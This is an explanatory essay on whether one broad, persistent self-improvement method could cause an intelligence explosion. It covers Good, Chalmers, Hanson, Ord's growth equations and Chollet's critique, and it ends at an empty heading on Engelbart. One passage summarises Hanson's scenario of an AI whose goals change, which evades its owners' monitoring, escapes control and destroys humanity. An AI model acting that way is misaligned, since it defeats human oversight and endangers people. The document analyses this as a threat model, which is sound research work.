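# Could one broad self-improvement method that keeps yielding gains produce an intelligence explosion?

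## The argument and its two assumptions

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise of artificial intelligence (AI) from about human level to far beyond it, driven by AI improving AI. An AI system that is good at designing AI systems improves itself or builds a better successor, and the improved system does the same, so each round starts from a higher level. A self-improvement method is a procedure for training, rewriting or redesigning a system, which that system or its successor can then apply again.

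Researchers have many methods for making AI better, but most improve only a few abilities, and only for a while. People who expect a single method to produce an intelligence explosion have in mind a rarer kind, one that would improve nearly every ability and keep doing so as the system became ten, a hundred or a thousand times more capable.

People have speculated about an intelligence explosion for almost as long as computers have existed. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that once machines began to think, they would probably soon surpass human abilities. Muehlhauser (2012) writes in *AI Risk & Opportunity* that the statistician I. J. Good first described the explosion in 1959.

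### Good's argument

Later writers quote the version in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. A machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity also surpasses humans at designing machines, because that is one of those activities. It could therefore design a still better machine, and the resulting sequence of machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

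Good's argument assumes that the machine has broad abilities and that its improvement continues. He defines the machine as better than people at all intellectual activities, so its breadth is true by definition. He also writes that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which holds only if each later machine can improve on itself about as readily as the first did. He said little about the method, beyond expecting the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and he declined to guess what principles the later machines would devise.

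### Chalmers's extendible method

Good's reasoning starts from a machine that is already far more intelligent than any human. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) quotes Good's passage in full and adds the earlier steps, dividing the path into three stages: AI at least as intelligent as an average human, AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and superintelligence, which he defines as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Good's argument covers only the last stage. For the second stage, Chalmers supplies a new argument about how people will have built the first human-level system.

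Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it and thereby get more intelligent systems. He argues that if human-level AI arrives, an extendible method will have produced it. In that case, people will soon be able to extend the method, and doing so will yield AI more intelligent than any human. As he points out, the later steps follow from the definition, so the argument depends entirely on the first step.

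This step is not trivial, because some ways of making human-level intelligence are not obviously extendible. The standard way at present is biological reproduction, and parents who got better at it would not have cleverer children, though genetic engineering might one day change that. Chalmers puts brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a human brain on a computer, in the same class, because past a certain point a more exact copy of a brain would not be more intelligent. Emulations could still help indirectly, since they could run on faster hardware or in large clusters and do research on other kinds of AI.

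Chalmers views directly written programs, machine learning and artificial evolution differently. People can improve almost any program, and they can improve a learning algorithm or run it for longer. A summary of the argument on the forum LessWrong adds Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's list of features that would make a human-level AI easy to extend. Its owners could give it more computing resources, copy it and edit it, none of which is possible with a newborn child. The systems that now come closest to human level are products of machine learning, so on this point the field has developed as Chalmers's argument requires.

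A method counts as extendible even if it improves easily only once, taking AI from just below the best human to just above. To get from there to superintelligence, Chalmers relies on the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He considers this the most crucial assumption in the argument. It need not hold forever or for every kind of system. If superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence on some reasonable scale, and each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, 49 generations are enough.

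Chalmers also describes how the thesis could fail. A 10 percent increase in intelligence might lead to a 5 percent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on, in which case intelligence would never rise more than about 21 percent above its starting point. He regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion, but doubts that they would set in so soon. As evidence, he compares Turing with an average human. Turing was not enormously more able, yet he could design a computer, while the average human could design nothing of importance. This is some reason to think that a small lead in ability can matter a great deal to a designer. It is much weaker evidence about a long series of improvements, because a single comparison between two people doesn't show whether the twentieth gain in ability would lead to as much further improvement as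 the first.

### Hanson's statement of what it would take

The sharpest statement of the assumptions comes from an opponent of the idea, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. He debated it at length with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of its leading defenders, in an exchange that the institute published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom", a term associated with that debate, is the informal name for a sudden explosion inside one project. Hanson returned to the subject in Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), an essay against a proposed pause in AI research.

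*"What Are Reasonable AI Fears?" by Robin Hanson* (Panickssery, 2023) reproduces Hanson's passage on foom, which describes an AI system that tries to improve itself and finds a far faster way to do so than any earlier one. The new method works across a very wide range of tasks and "over a great many ..." (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten). Hanson described this scenario in order to reject it. He put the probability of his full scenario at much less than one percent, partly because technologies with even one of its main features are rare.

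Hanson is a critic, so his summary may be unfair, and his scenario does contain more than some of the people he criticises would accept. But earlier in 2023 he had described the same central fear, that a small AI venture could stumble on "a single extremely potent innovation" and grow from a tiny part of the world economy to something more powerful than all the rest. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply from a writer in Yudkowsky's camp, rejects most of Hanson's reasoning but grants that this description is fairly accurate.

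Hanson's version is more demanding than Chalmers's, since a hundredfold rise is two orders of magnitude, well short of "a great many". Part of the gap arises because Chalmers measures intelligence while Hanson measures power. A venture that begins as a tiny fraction of the world economy must multiply its power many thousands of times to outweigh it, and nobody knows how much intelligence that would take. A method could therefore meet Chalmers's condition but not Hanson's.

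### The premises

Put together, the contributions of Good, Chalmers and Hanson give an argument with four premises and a conclusion.

1. There is a self-improvement method that an AI system of about human level can apply to itself or to its successor.
2. The method is broad: it improves most abilities.
3. The method persists: its gains continue over many orders of magnitude.
4. The gains speed up the next round of improvement.
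5. So AI goes rapidly from about human level to far beyond it.

Breadth is the range of abilities that a method improves. Persistence is how far its gains continue before it saturates, meaning that further rounds add almost nothing. The argument's two assumptions are that the method is broad and that it is persistent, and together they distinguish it from ordinary ways of improving AI. Neither property implies the other, since a method could make a system slightly better at everything and then saturate, or keep improving a single skill for a very long time.

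If no such method exists, AI still advances, but at the pace human researchers can manage. Chalmers uses the term "failure of takeoff" for the case where more intelligent systems are possible in principle but humans are not in a position to build them.

Without breadth, the outcome is a superhuman specialist. A program might improve without limit at one board game and still be unable to read a contract. A specialist in AI research is the exception, because even if it could only design AI, it could design successors with other abilities. Chalmers's argument allows for this case. It requires one capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a link between that capacity and others that people care about, such as doing science. The link can be indirect, with better designers creating systems that have those other abilities. Chalmers leaves open how strong the link would be, although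 he expects it to be strong enough to make any explosion interesting. Many people in the AI industry assume that it is strong. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, describes the inference that superintelligence in every domain would arrive shortly after the automation of AI research as "almost the default story of AI progress".

A broad method that stops yielding gains produces only one jump in capability. The jump may be large, and if it starts near human level, it may end well above it, with great consequences for anyone who competes with the resulting systems. Any further rise requires humans or machines to find another method, and the argument gives no reason to expect that to happen quickly. In principle, a series of methods, each taking over as the last one saturates, could have the same effect as a single method that keeps yielding gains.

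The term "self-improvement" does not by itself imply the premise about feedback, though it seems to. A method could make a system better at medicine, law and translation in every round without making it any better at carrying out the next round. Progress would then be steady and might eventually go very far, but other projects, regulators and the rest of the economy could keep up with it, so the argument could not conclude that progress would be rapid. Chalmers's proportionality thesis yields a sequence of ever more intelligent systems but does not specify the time between them, so he separately assumes that such systems would run on much faster hardware than the human brain. Even so, he stipulates only that each stage after human-level AI would take decades at most, which is slow by the standards of foom, though he thinks years would not be an unreasonable guess for the last stage. The strength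 of feedback needed for anything faster can be worked out with arithmetic.

### What the explosion does not require

Hanson's scenario has further parts. The system changes from a tool that people use into an agent that acts on its own to reach its goals, and those goals change radically as it grows. The project keeps its powerful technique secret for a long time, and the owners fail to notice what is happening even though they test and monitor a very profitable product. Each addition makes the full scenario less probable, and Hanson's estimate of much less than one percent covers all of it. These parts describe a catastrophe in which an AI escapes control and destroys humanity, but an intelligence explosion could happen without them.

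The argument does not require AI systems to have agency. Engineers can run the loop themselves, using each system as a tool for designing the next, and capability would rise just as it would if the system acted alone. An AI with its own goals might even be an obstacle. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* argues that AI systems would have the same reason to hesitate as humans, because nobody can reliably ensure that a more capable successor will share its maker's goals. Chalmers also thinks that a lack of motivation, in humans or AI systems, is the most likely thing to prevent an explosion. A change in a system's goals affects what it does with its abilities but has no direct effect on how fast they grow.

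Secrecy matters for foom, which by definition takes place inside one project. If the method leaked, many projects would apply it, and AI as a whole would still improve very quickly, but no single project would win.

One of Hanson's extra requirements does bear on the explosion itself. In his earlier statement, he added that the growing system would have to be extremely good at managing its own internal coordination, which is a problem for every large organisation. If coordination gets harder as the system grows, the gains shrink, and the question becomes whether they can persist. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* argues that this problem would be small compared with a superintelligent AI's powers. That may be true, but it doesn't explain how a system would get through the earlier rounds of self-improvement, before it is superintelligent.

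### Three questions for any method

Whether a particular method fits the argument depends on how many abilities it improves, how far its gains go before they shrink or stop, and whether those gains speed up the next round of improvement.

The answers depend partly on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers observes that for any measure on which his argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. If a method doubles a system's score every year, its progress looks explosive on the original scale but steady on a logarithmic one. Whether gains persist therefore has to be judged on a scale that tracks something people care about, such as the problems a system can solve or the research it can do. Sustained gains in a game rating or benchmark score may matter less than they appear to.

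The questions also apply to systems that are far below human level overall. Chalmers noted that the loop could in principle begin with a much weaker system, if it could improve itself or design something better. He considered humans the clearest example of a system that can amplify intelligence in this way, and was unsure whether any less intelligent system could.

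## When repeated gains add up to an explosion

Whether a self-improvement method produces an intelligence explosion depends on how large its gains are in total and how long they take to arrive. A method may produce an explosion even if it stops yielding gains after ten rounds, and endless gains don't guarantee one.

With Chalmers's shrinking gains of 10 percent, 5 percent, 2.5 percent and so on, the total improvement levels off. The same happens with much larger gains if they halve each round. With gains of 50 percent, 25 percent, 12.5 percent and so on, a system that starts at 1 goes to 1.5, then to about 1.88, then to about 2.11. The method keeps yielding gains after that, but the first three rounds bring most of the total improvement, and the system never passes 2.4.

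Gains can also add up without limit but too slowly to matter. If the first round adds 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on, the total eventually passes every number. But passing 20 takes about 270 million rounds, or roughly 750,000 years at one round a day.

Suppose a method doubles a system's ability ten times and then stops working. The system is now 1,024 times as capable as it was at the start. If superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, as in Chalmers's illustration, seven doublings would be enough for a system that started at human level.

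A method can therefore have limits and still produce an explosion, as long as those limits lie far enough above human level and its rounds are short enough for the rise to be rapid. Yudkowsky wrote a long report on this in 2013, and its announcement, *New report*, describes the key issue as whether reinvested gains in cognition die out or grow explosively.

### McDermott's objection and the replies

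The AI researcher Drew McDermott raised shrinking gains as an objection in a 2012 symposium on Chalmers's paper. In his reply, Chalmers quotes McDermott's formal point that a series of increases "each exponentially smaller than the previous one, will reach a limit". The series that begins with 50 percent is an example. McDermott added that no method is extendible without limits, so an extendible method might exist and still not extend far enough. According to Awret's *Introduction* to the symposium (2012), McDermott also doubted each of the routes that Chalmers had proposed, and he doubted that hardware would keep improving smoothly, because breakthroughs in hardware design are discontinuous and unpredictable.

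Chalmers answers the formal point with his definitions, which stipulate that each system exceeds the one before by at least a fixed positive amount δ. The series therefore cannot converge to a limit, and it reaches a target 100 units away in at most 100/δ rounds. This resolves the logical problem, but anyone who expects gains to shrink will now deny that each system can build a successor that is better by at least δ. Chalmers accepts that this premise is open to question.

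His second answer matters more for the idea of a single method. He needs an extendible method only for the first step past human level, so its limits don't trouble him. After that, he expects systems to keep inventing better methods as they become more intelligent, and he doesn't think one method is likely to take AI from human level to far beyond it. So the philosopher who made the argument most carefully doesn't defend its single-method version. His version depends on finding each new method before the previous one stops yielding gains, and the record of any one method is little evidence of how often that would happen.

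Chalmers offers reasons for optimism. He contrasts hill-climbing, where a designer makes a series of small improvements, with "hill-leaping", where a more intelligent designer jumps to a distant and much better design. He also thinks it would be extremely surprising if evolution had come close to the best design in a vast space of possibilities. These are good reasons to believe that greater than human intelligence is possible, but weaker reasons to believe that each system would find improvements as readily as the last, and Chalmers himself says he has no knockdown argument. He was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries focused on the proportionality thesis, although Awret credits one contributor, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander, with arguing that increases in intelligence may bring diminishing returns in the ability to design.

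A teacher in the audience at one of Chalmers's talks challenged Good's argument for an intelligence explosion by replacing "design" with "teaching". By the same reasoning, a superteacher who surpasses every existing teacher could teach still better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone would expect that to happen. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better, and that the limits of the brain would eventually bring diminishing returns. A defender of the original argument has to explain why designing AI is different. One difference is that AI designers can enlarge the system they are working on, while teachers can't enlarge their pupils' brains.

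McDermott also made a more technical objection. He formalised an extendible method as one in which each step produces a program that can quickly solve all problems up to a certain size in an NP-complete class, with that size growing at each step. Nobody knows a fast general way to solve NP-complete problems, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. If they are right, no method is extendible in McDermott's sense. Muehlhauser and Salamon replied that they shared this belief, but that an intelligence explosion requires only a program that improves itself until it vastly outperforms humans. Humans can't solve every NP-complete problem quickly either, so a program could surpass them without being able to do so. Muehlhauser reported that McDermott accepted the rebuttal. The rebuttal doesn't address McDermott's simpler doubt about whether the available methods go far enough, for which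 Muehlhauser referred readers to Chalmers.

### The growth equation

Chalmers and McDermott argued about the size of the gains in each round and paid less attention to how long the rounds would take. Economists and AI researchers who want to include time usually write an equation that links the speed of progress to the level already reached:

speed of progress = k × A^(feedback exponent)

Here A is the system's level on some measure and k is a constant. The feedback exponent is the percentage by which progress speeds up when A rises by one percent, counting every feedback loop and holding outside inputs, such as chip supply, fixed. The exponent is 1 if doubling A doubles the speed of progress, below 1 if the speed less than doubles, and above 1 if it more than doubles.

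The philosopher Toby Ord sets out the consequences of different exponents in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which the research organisation Forethought published in August 2026. An exponent of 0 gives linear growth. Between 0 and 1, growth is faster than linear but slower than exponential. At one half, for instance, A grows with the square of time. An exponent of exactly 1 gives exponential growth, with a fixed doubling time. Above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and A reaches infinity in a finite time.

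Mathematicians call that last outcome a singularity, and Ord uses the word only in this strict sense. An intelligence explosion doesn't require one. Ord isn't sure anyone in the field believes a real system would ever reach infinity. The equation has to fail before then, but until it does, it may describe a very large rise quite well.

The three regimes differ in how their doubling times change. Each doubling takes 2^(1 − feedback exponent) times as long as the last. With an exponent of 1.2, that factor is 0.87, so if the first doubling takes a year, the second takes about ten and a half months, and infinitely many doublings fit into about 7.7 years. With an exponent of 0.8, each doubling takes about 15 percent longer than the last, so if the first takes a year, the tenth takes about three and a half years.

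| Feedback exponent | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings (1,024-fold) | Time for twenty doublings (about a million-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.5 years | 20 years | 101 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1.2 | 0.3 years | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |

*All times assume that the first doubling takes one year.*

The exponent makes an enormous difference over a millionfold rise, but over a thousandfold rise the slowest case takes about three and a half times as long as the fastest, and the length of the first doubling can matter more. If the first doubling took a month, a system with an exponent of 0.8 would be a thousand times better in 20 months, well ahead of a system with an exponent of 1.2 whose first doubling took a year. An exponent of 1 separates progress that speeds up in percentage terms from progress that slows down in percentage terms. Many discussions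 treat it as the line between explosion and no explosion, but a system whose percentage growth is slowing can still improve a great deal if it starts fast enough.

The exponent combines two opposing effects. In a model that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, the speed of progress depends on the amount of research labour and the stock of existing ideas. Doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output if they duplicate one another's work, and Ord uses λ, which is at most 1, for the strength of labour's contribution. New ideas also get harder to find, and he uses β for how much this slows progress. With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent is 1 − β, which is always below 1.

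AI changes this because, if AI systems do the research, research labour equals the available compute multiplied by the efficiency with which they use it, so labour grows in step with A. The exponent becomes 1 + λ − β. That is 1.2 if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, and 0.8 if the two values are swapped. Progress accelerates by itself only if the extra labour outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and whether it does in AI research is an empirical question.

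Ord points out that A in this model stands for efficiency, so the outcome would be an explosion of labour, with ever more workers of the same ability. He treats this as something like a lower bound on what could happen, since the systems could also research how to become more intelligent. That holds only if the systems are already good enough researchers.

The philosopher David Thorstad, one of the main critics of the intelligence explosion idea, argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) that the claim that self-improving systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human rests on implausible assumptions about growth. Unlimited acceleration does require a strong assumption. If the exponent in the equation stays at 1.2 forever, a one percent improvement speeds up research by 1.2 percent at the start, and by just as much once the system is a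 million times better, which is hard to believe. But if the exponent stayed above 1 for ten doublings and then collapsed, the system would already be a thousand times better, and this is a much weaker assumption.

### Improvement comes in rounds

In the growth equation, progress feeds back into itself continuously. In practice, developers have to train a model before it can help design the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the "generation time", and his main result is that it determines whether a true singularity is possible.

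If every round takes at least a week, A can never reach infinity in a finite time, however quickly the gains grow, because only finitely many rounds fit into any period and each adds a finite amount. Suppose that each round adds the square of the current level. In the continuous equation, this corresponds to an exponent of 2 and leads to a singularity. In rounds of fixed length, a system that starts at 2 goes to 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. These numbers stay finite, but that would not make the fifth system much easier to deal with.

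Ord proves that a singularity in discrete rounds requires both unlimited total gain over all rounds and generation times that shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on shrink fast enough, because they add up to 2. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on add up to infinity, so they rule out a singularity however much the system improves in each round.

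Ord's clearest example is one that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Computing speeds had been doubling at regular intervals. If AI researchers running on those computers did all the work of improving them, each doubling would also double the researchers' speed. The first doubling might take two years, the second one year and the third six months. After four years the speed would be infinite, assuming the researchers never ran short of ideas, money or factories. Chalmers uses the term "speed explosion" for a similar pattern, in which an ever-faster design cycle approaches a limit point.

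Under Ord's conditions, the series that adds 1/n in round n would produce a singularity if the generation times shrank only slightly faster than 1/n, for example as 1/n^1.01. This holds even though the series needs 270 million rounds to add 20. If the first round took a month, the total gain would pass 20 after about a year and a half, but each round would by then have to take about eight thousandths of a second. The mathematics is correct, but nobody could train, test or even copy a large system in that time.

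Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. The loops that contribute to AI progress run at very different speeds. It takes decades to develop a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips, and months to design a better training process. Rewriting a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work, can take seconds. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* also ranks software improvements as having the shortest delays and chip production the longest, because chip production requires new factories.

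The fastest loop would not set the overall pace, because it can improve only a small part of the system. A model that keeps rewriting its own scaffold may get somewhat better, but *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that its gains would probably level off because the model itself stays the same. Further progress would then have to wait for one of the slower loops.

Once generation times reach their minimum, A's growth depends on the gain in each round. A grows linearly if every round adds the same amount, and exponentially if every round adds the same percentage. A gain of 50 percent a round multiplies A by 2.25 a year if a round takes six months, and by about 130 if it takes one month.

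Ord considers constant percentage gains quite plausible and sketches how an explosion would then unfold. At first, human researchers drive ordinary exponential growth. As AI takes over more of the research, the generation time falls and the growth rate rises, so progress is faster than exponential. When the generation time can't fall any further, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate than before. Much later, it flattens out as the system approaches a ceiling.

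This scenario has no singularity, but a 130-fold rise in a year is an intelligence explosion by any ordinary standard. Even a much smaller change could be dangerous. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast but otherwise left its course unchanged, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

The yearly improvement rises from 2.25-fold to 130-fold only if shorter rounds achieve as much as longer ones, which is far from certain. A team that releases a new model every month instead of every six months has less time for experiments and training between releases. If its gain falls from 50 percent a round to 7 percent, twelve rounds a year produce the same 2.25-fold improvement as two rounds did. A short generation time is therefore evidence of an explosion only when the gain per round stays about as large.

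### Where the gains could end

People who write about intelligence explosions sometimes take it for granted that the process would go on until it reached the limits of intelligence itself. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists several ceilings that it might reach, some of them much lower:

- Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict everything in a chaotic one.
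- Intelligence may need resources, and the solar system has only one star. Expansion to others would be slow.
- The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- The best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible algorithm.
- Training data may contain too little about some subjects, especially knowledge that people can't easily put into words.
- The first system may have weaknesses of its own that stop the ascent before any of these limits come into play.

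The limits of intelligence itself and of the solar system's resources are so remote that an explosion could run its course before they mattered. The other limits could lie anywhere, including just above human level. Listing possible limits doesn't tell us how high they are, so we can't conclude from the list that an explosion would fizzle out, but we also can't assume that it would stop only at something like omniscience. The limits on chips, neural networks and training data apply to particular methods. A system that reached one of them could keep improving if it found a different kind of chip or algorithm, or a new source of data. Chalmers expects such a succession of methods.

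Growth could also end because the system becomes harder to improve as it grows. Ord mentions that the strain of increasing size or complexity might halt progress long before the system was optimal in any sense. Hanson's concern about internal coordination is an example. The simple growth equation can't represent such a halt, because its diminishing returns slow progress without ever stopping it. With an exponent of 0.8, even the hundredth doubling arrives eventually. Ord regards this as a by-product of the formula, and slightly more flexible equations can easily produce a plateau.

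### What measurements can settle

Ord warns that researchers can't predict the long-run outcome by measuring the feedback exponent today. Whether growth leads to a singularity depends on the whole future relationship between the level of AI and the speed of progress, and measurements cover only the past. Strong gains later could make up for weak ones now, and the reverse is equally possible.

One of his examples shows how a good fit can mislead. Suppose the speed of progress is proportional to A multiplied by its own logarithm. This could happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of researchers grew. Growth would then be faster than any exponential but would never reach infinity, which is why the futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this formula. A researcher who measured the exponent when A was about 150 would get 1.2, the value that produced a singularity in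 the table above, but the true exponent would be falling towards 1 without ever reaching it.

The difference is much smaller for a finite rise. Starting from that point, ten doublings take 6.7 times as long as the first doubling under Kurzweil's formula, and 5.8 times as long under a constant exponent of 1.2. The two theories make nearly the same prediction about a thousandfold rise, even though they disagree completely about infinity. Ord's warning therefore matters less for the ordinary idea of an intelligence explosion than for the strict idea of a singularity. It still applies, because a ceiling could arrive suddenly, with no sign of it in the earlier data.

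Rising growth rates can be misread in a similar way. If a measure of AI ability grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third, and the pattern continued, it would not be heading for a singularity, according to Ord, though many people would conclude that it was. By his formula, the measure would still rise more than a thousandfold in a year.

Ord still counts an exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and an exponent below 1 as some evidence against it. He also recommends watching whether the exponent is rising or falling and how much further the generation time can shrink, and he suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times. The exponent is hardest to interpret when it is close to 1, because a small error can then reverse the long-run forecast. The available measures of AI ability are rough,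 and the exponent can also change with the choice of scale.

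## Precedents outside AI: human intelligence, science and Engelbart's tools

Measurements of AI cover only a few years, so both sides of the debate have looked for longer records elsewhere. They most often cite the evolution of human intelligence, the growth of science, and Engelbart's 1960s project, which tried to use computer tools to build better ones.

### From apes to humans

Human brains are roughly three times as large as chimpanzee brains, and the two lineages separated a few million years ago, a short time for evolution. Humans have since learned to farm, write and walk on the Moon, while chimpanzees still live much as they did. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that a modest change in a mind can bring very broad and lasting gains.

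In *Surprised by Brains* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines two observers who have never seen intelligence arguing about whether early humans will ever amount to much. The sceptic points out that chimpanzees share 95 percent of their genome with these hominids, so chimpanzees ought to be 95 percent as good at trading ideas. The believer suspects that a small difference in brains could have a much larger effect, but can only guess why. Perhaps learning compounds during childhood, or perhaps cognition has a threshold, so that lacking a single part makes a very large difference. Yudkowsky meant the dialogue to counter the feeling that a change as large as the rise of human intelligence is absurd, and didn't claim that it shows how probable another one is.

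The gains were broad. As Yudkowsky notes in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, MIRI, 2017), people can function on the Moon, although natural selection never prepared them for it. He also finds a hint in the fossil record that the gains persisted. Large brains have biological drawbacks, so evolution keeps enlarging them only while the benefit of extra brain tissue outweighs those drawbacks. Hominid brains grew for millions of years, so he infers that the benefit was rising, presumably because the wiring was improving too. This is some evidence against the idea that intelligence had already reached diminishing returns in apes. But *New report* describes it as evidence about reproductive fitness, not a measure of how much intelligence a larger brain adds. The benefit of a bigger brain might have come from courtship or from quarrels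 within the group.

Hanson gives most of the credit to culture. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, he says that according to the literature on human uniqueness, language and cultural evolution came from several modest improvements in the brain, with no clear change in its architecture. Once people could learn from one another, each generation began with what earlier ones had discovered. Hanson says evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains would influence his view of AI, so this is one of the few points in the dispute that biologists could help settle.

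If culture accounts for most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees, the step from one to the other may also be impossible to repeat. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, describes it as a step from zero to one, consisting of symbolic language and cumulative technology. An AI system trained on human writing already has access to both, so it can't acquire them for the first time again. Yudkowsky would answer that human culture has an obvious defect, because every newborn has to start from scratch, while software can copy what another program has learned. Direct copying between minds might be a further step of the same kind, though nobody can infer its size from the last one.

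The AI researcher Paul Christiano has added that chimpanzees are bad at making and using technology partly because evolution wasn't selecting them for it. AI developers, by contrast, are always looking for useful abilities, so they would probably find and exploit weak versions of a powerful ability long before the strong one. If so, the gap between apes and humans is larger than the jump we should expect in AI.

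Human evolution is a poor match for Good's argument about self-improvement. Larger brains didn't make natural selection any better at improving brains, and brains have hardly grown since modern humans appeared, while technology has advanced enormously. The feedback was cultural, with knowledge helping people find more knowledge. This is good evidence that one method can work across many areas, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if a mind could redesign itself.

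### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson treats the arrival of humans as one of a series of accelerations in growth. By his estimates, the foraging economy doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming economy about every 1,000 years, and the industrial economy about every 15 years. Farming sped up growth roughly 250-fold, and industry sped it up roughly a further 65-fold.

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* reproduces a passage in which Hanson extrapolates the pattern. He expects another transition some time in the next few centuries, lasting about a decade, after which the world economy may double every few months or faster. He thinks AI is the most likely cause, and that another transition to still faster growth might follow within a year or two. An economy that doubles every three months grows sixteenfold in a year, so a leading critic of foom expects growth that many people would call an explosion.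 However, the extrapolation rests on very few transitions, and he mainly disputes that a single project would bring about the next one.

His reason is that the winners of these transitions have become less exclusive over time. When early humans acquired better brains, the improvement couldn't spread to chimpanzees, because species rarely exchange useful genes, so it spread only as humans did. Farming and industry also spread between peoples by imitation, which limited the advantage of whoever had them first. In his comments on *Surprised by Brains*, Hanson asks what barrier would stop innovations from leaking out of an AI project. Yudkowsky replies that a human can't install an improved cortical algorithm. That may explain why people would fall behind AI systems, but not why other AI systems would.

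### Science as a self-improving system

François Chollet, the creator of the deep-learning library Keras, rejected the idea in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that science is possibly the closest thing we have to a self-improving AI. Discoveries give scientists better theories, instruments and computers, which help them make more discoveries. Yet he thinks science advances at a roughly linear pace despite exponentially growing effort. He judges that physics made no more progress between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950.

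Chollet had made the argument in more detail five years earlier, in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012). He estimates there that the number of scientists rose about tenfold every fifty years in the twentieth century. He also writes that computers became a million times faster after 1960, while computer scientists' library of algorithms became only a few times better. He attributes this to the first people in a field making the discoveries that are both easy and important.

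To illustrate this, Chollet simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and a random difficulty. Researchers arrive one after another with equal amounts of effort, and each chooses the most valuable set of discoveries still available. On average, the first researcher achieved an impact of 801, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet treated the decline as exponential. He concluded that an AI doing research on itself would eventually slow almost to a standstill unless its resources grew exponentially, and that even then its progress could only be linear. He acknowledged that its progress might look exponential at first if there were enough big discoveries to make.

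The printed figures fall by 61 percent and then by 21 percent, whereas an exponential decline would remove the same percentage each time. In a pool like Chollet's, total impact grows roughly with the square root of total effort until researchers have found about two-thirds of what there is to find. A square root would give 801, 332 and 255, close to his figures. With square-root returns, exponentially growing effort produces exponential progress at half the rate, and an AI whose research speed rises in proportion to its knowledge advances at a steady rate until the pool begins to run out. The model still doesn't produce an explosion, but it doesn't support the early stagnation that Chollet inferred from it. He told readers to treat it as something from "a random blog", and his historical claim doesn't depend on it.

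Yudkowsky broadly accepts the claim about recent science. But he rejects Chollet's generalisation that self-improving systems grow linearly or along an S-curve in practice, citing the world economy, which has grown exponentially. Science and the economy may grow differently because science draws its people and money from the rest of society, while the economy as a whole produces its own inputs. If AI systems did the research that improved them, they would resemble the economy in this respect.

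By Chollet's figures, each fifty years of physics took ten times as much effort as the previous fifty to add the same amount of knowledge. A self-improving AI facing the same increase would speed up only if each step multiplied its capacity for research by more than ten. Advances in physics never multiplied research capacity by nearly that much, because a better theory of matter doesn't create more physicists in the way that a better AI design can create more AI researchers.

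Whether progress looks linear also depends on the scale. Princeton's Centre for Information Technology Policy (CITP) gives the example of computer chess, where ratings rose in almost a straight line for more than 30 years while computing power and algorithms improved exponentially. But chess ratings are a kind of logarithmic scale. Each additional 100 points gives a player an expected score of 64 percent against an opponent at the old level, which multiplies the odds in the player's favour by about 1.8. Measured in odds, the same programs improved exponentially. Chollet may be right that we didn't understand physics fifty times better in 1990 than in 1940, but nobody has a unit for measuring that understanding.

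Yudkowsky and Chollet also disagree about what holds science back. Chollet wrote that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in AI design, because most of our problem-solving ability lies in shared tools and institutions. In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster, though their computers don't. He guesses that progress might speed up only fiftyfold, since they would still have to wait for experiments, but even that would fit half a century of research into a year. Chollet's position implies that the speed-up would be close to zero.

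Yudkowsky blames much of the slow pace of science on bureaucracy and on how badly people combine their thinking. He cites an online game in which the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players led by four chess masters. If the main constraint is that people can share ideas only through slow speech and writing, AI systems might escape it. But a single game between a champion and weaker players is thin evidence for that, and a large group of AI systems doing research would also have coordination problems.

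### Engelbart and UberTool

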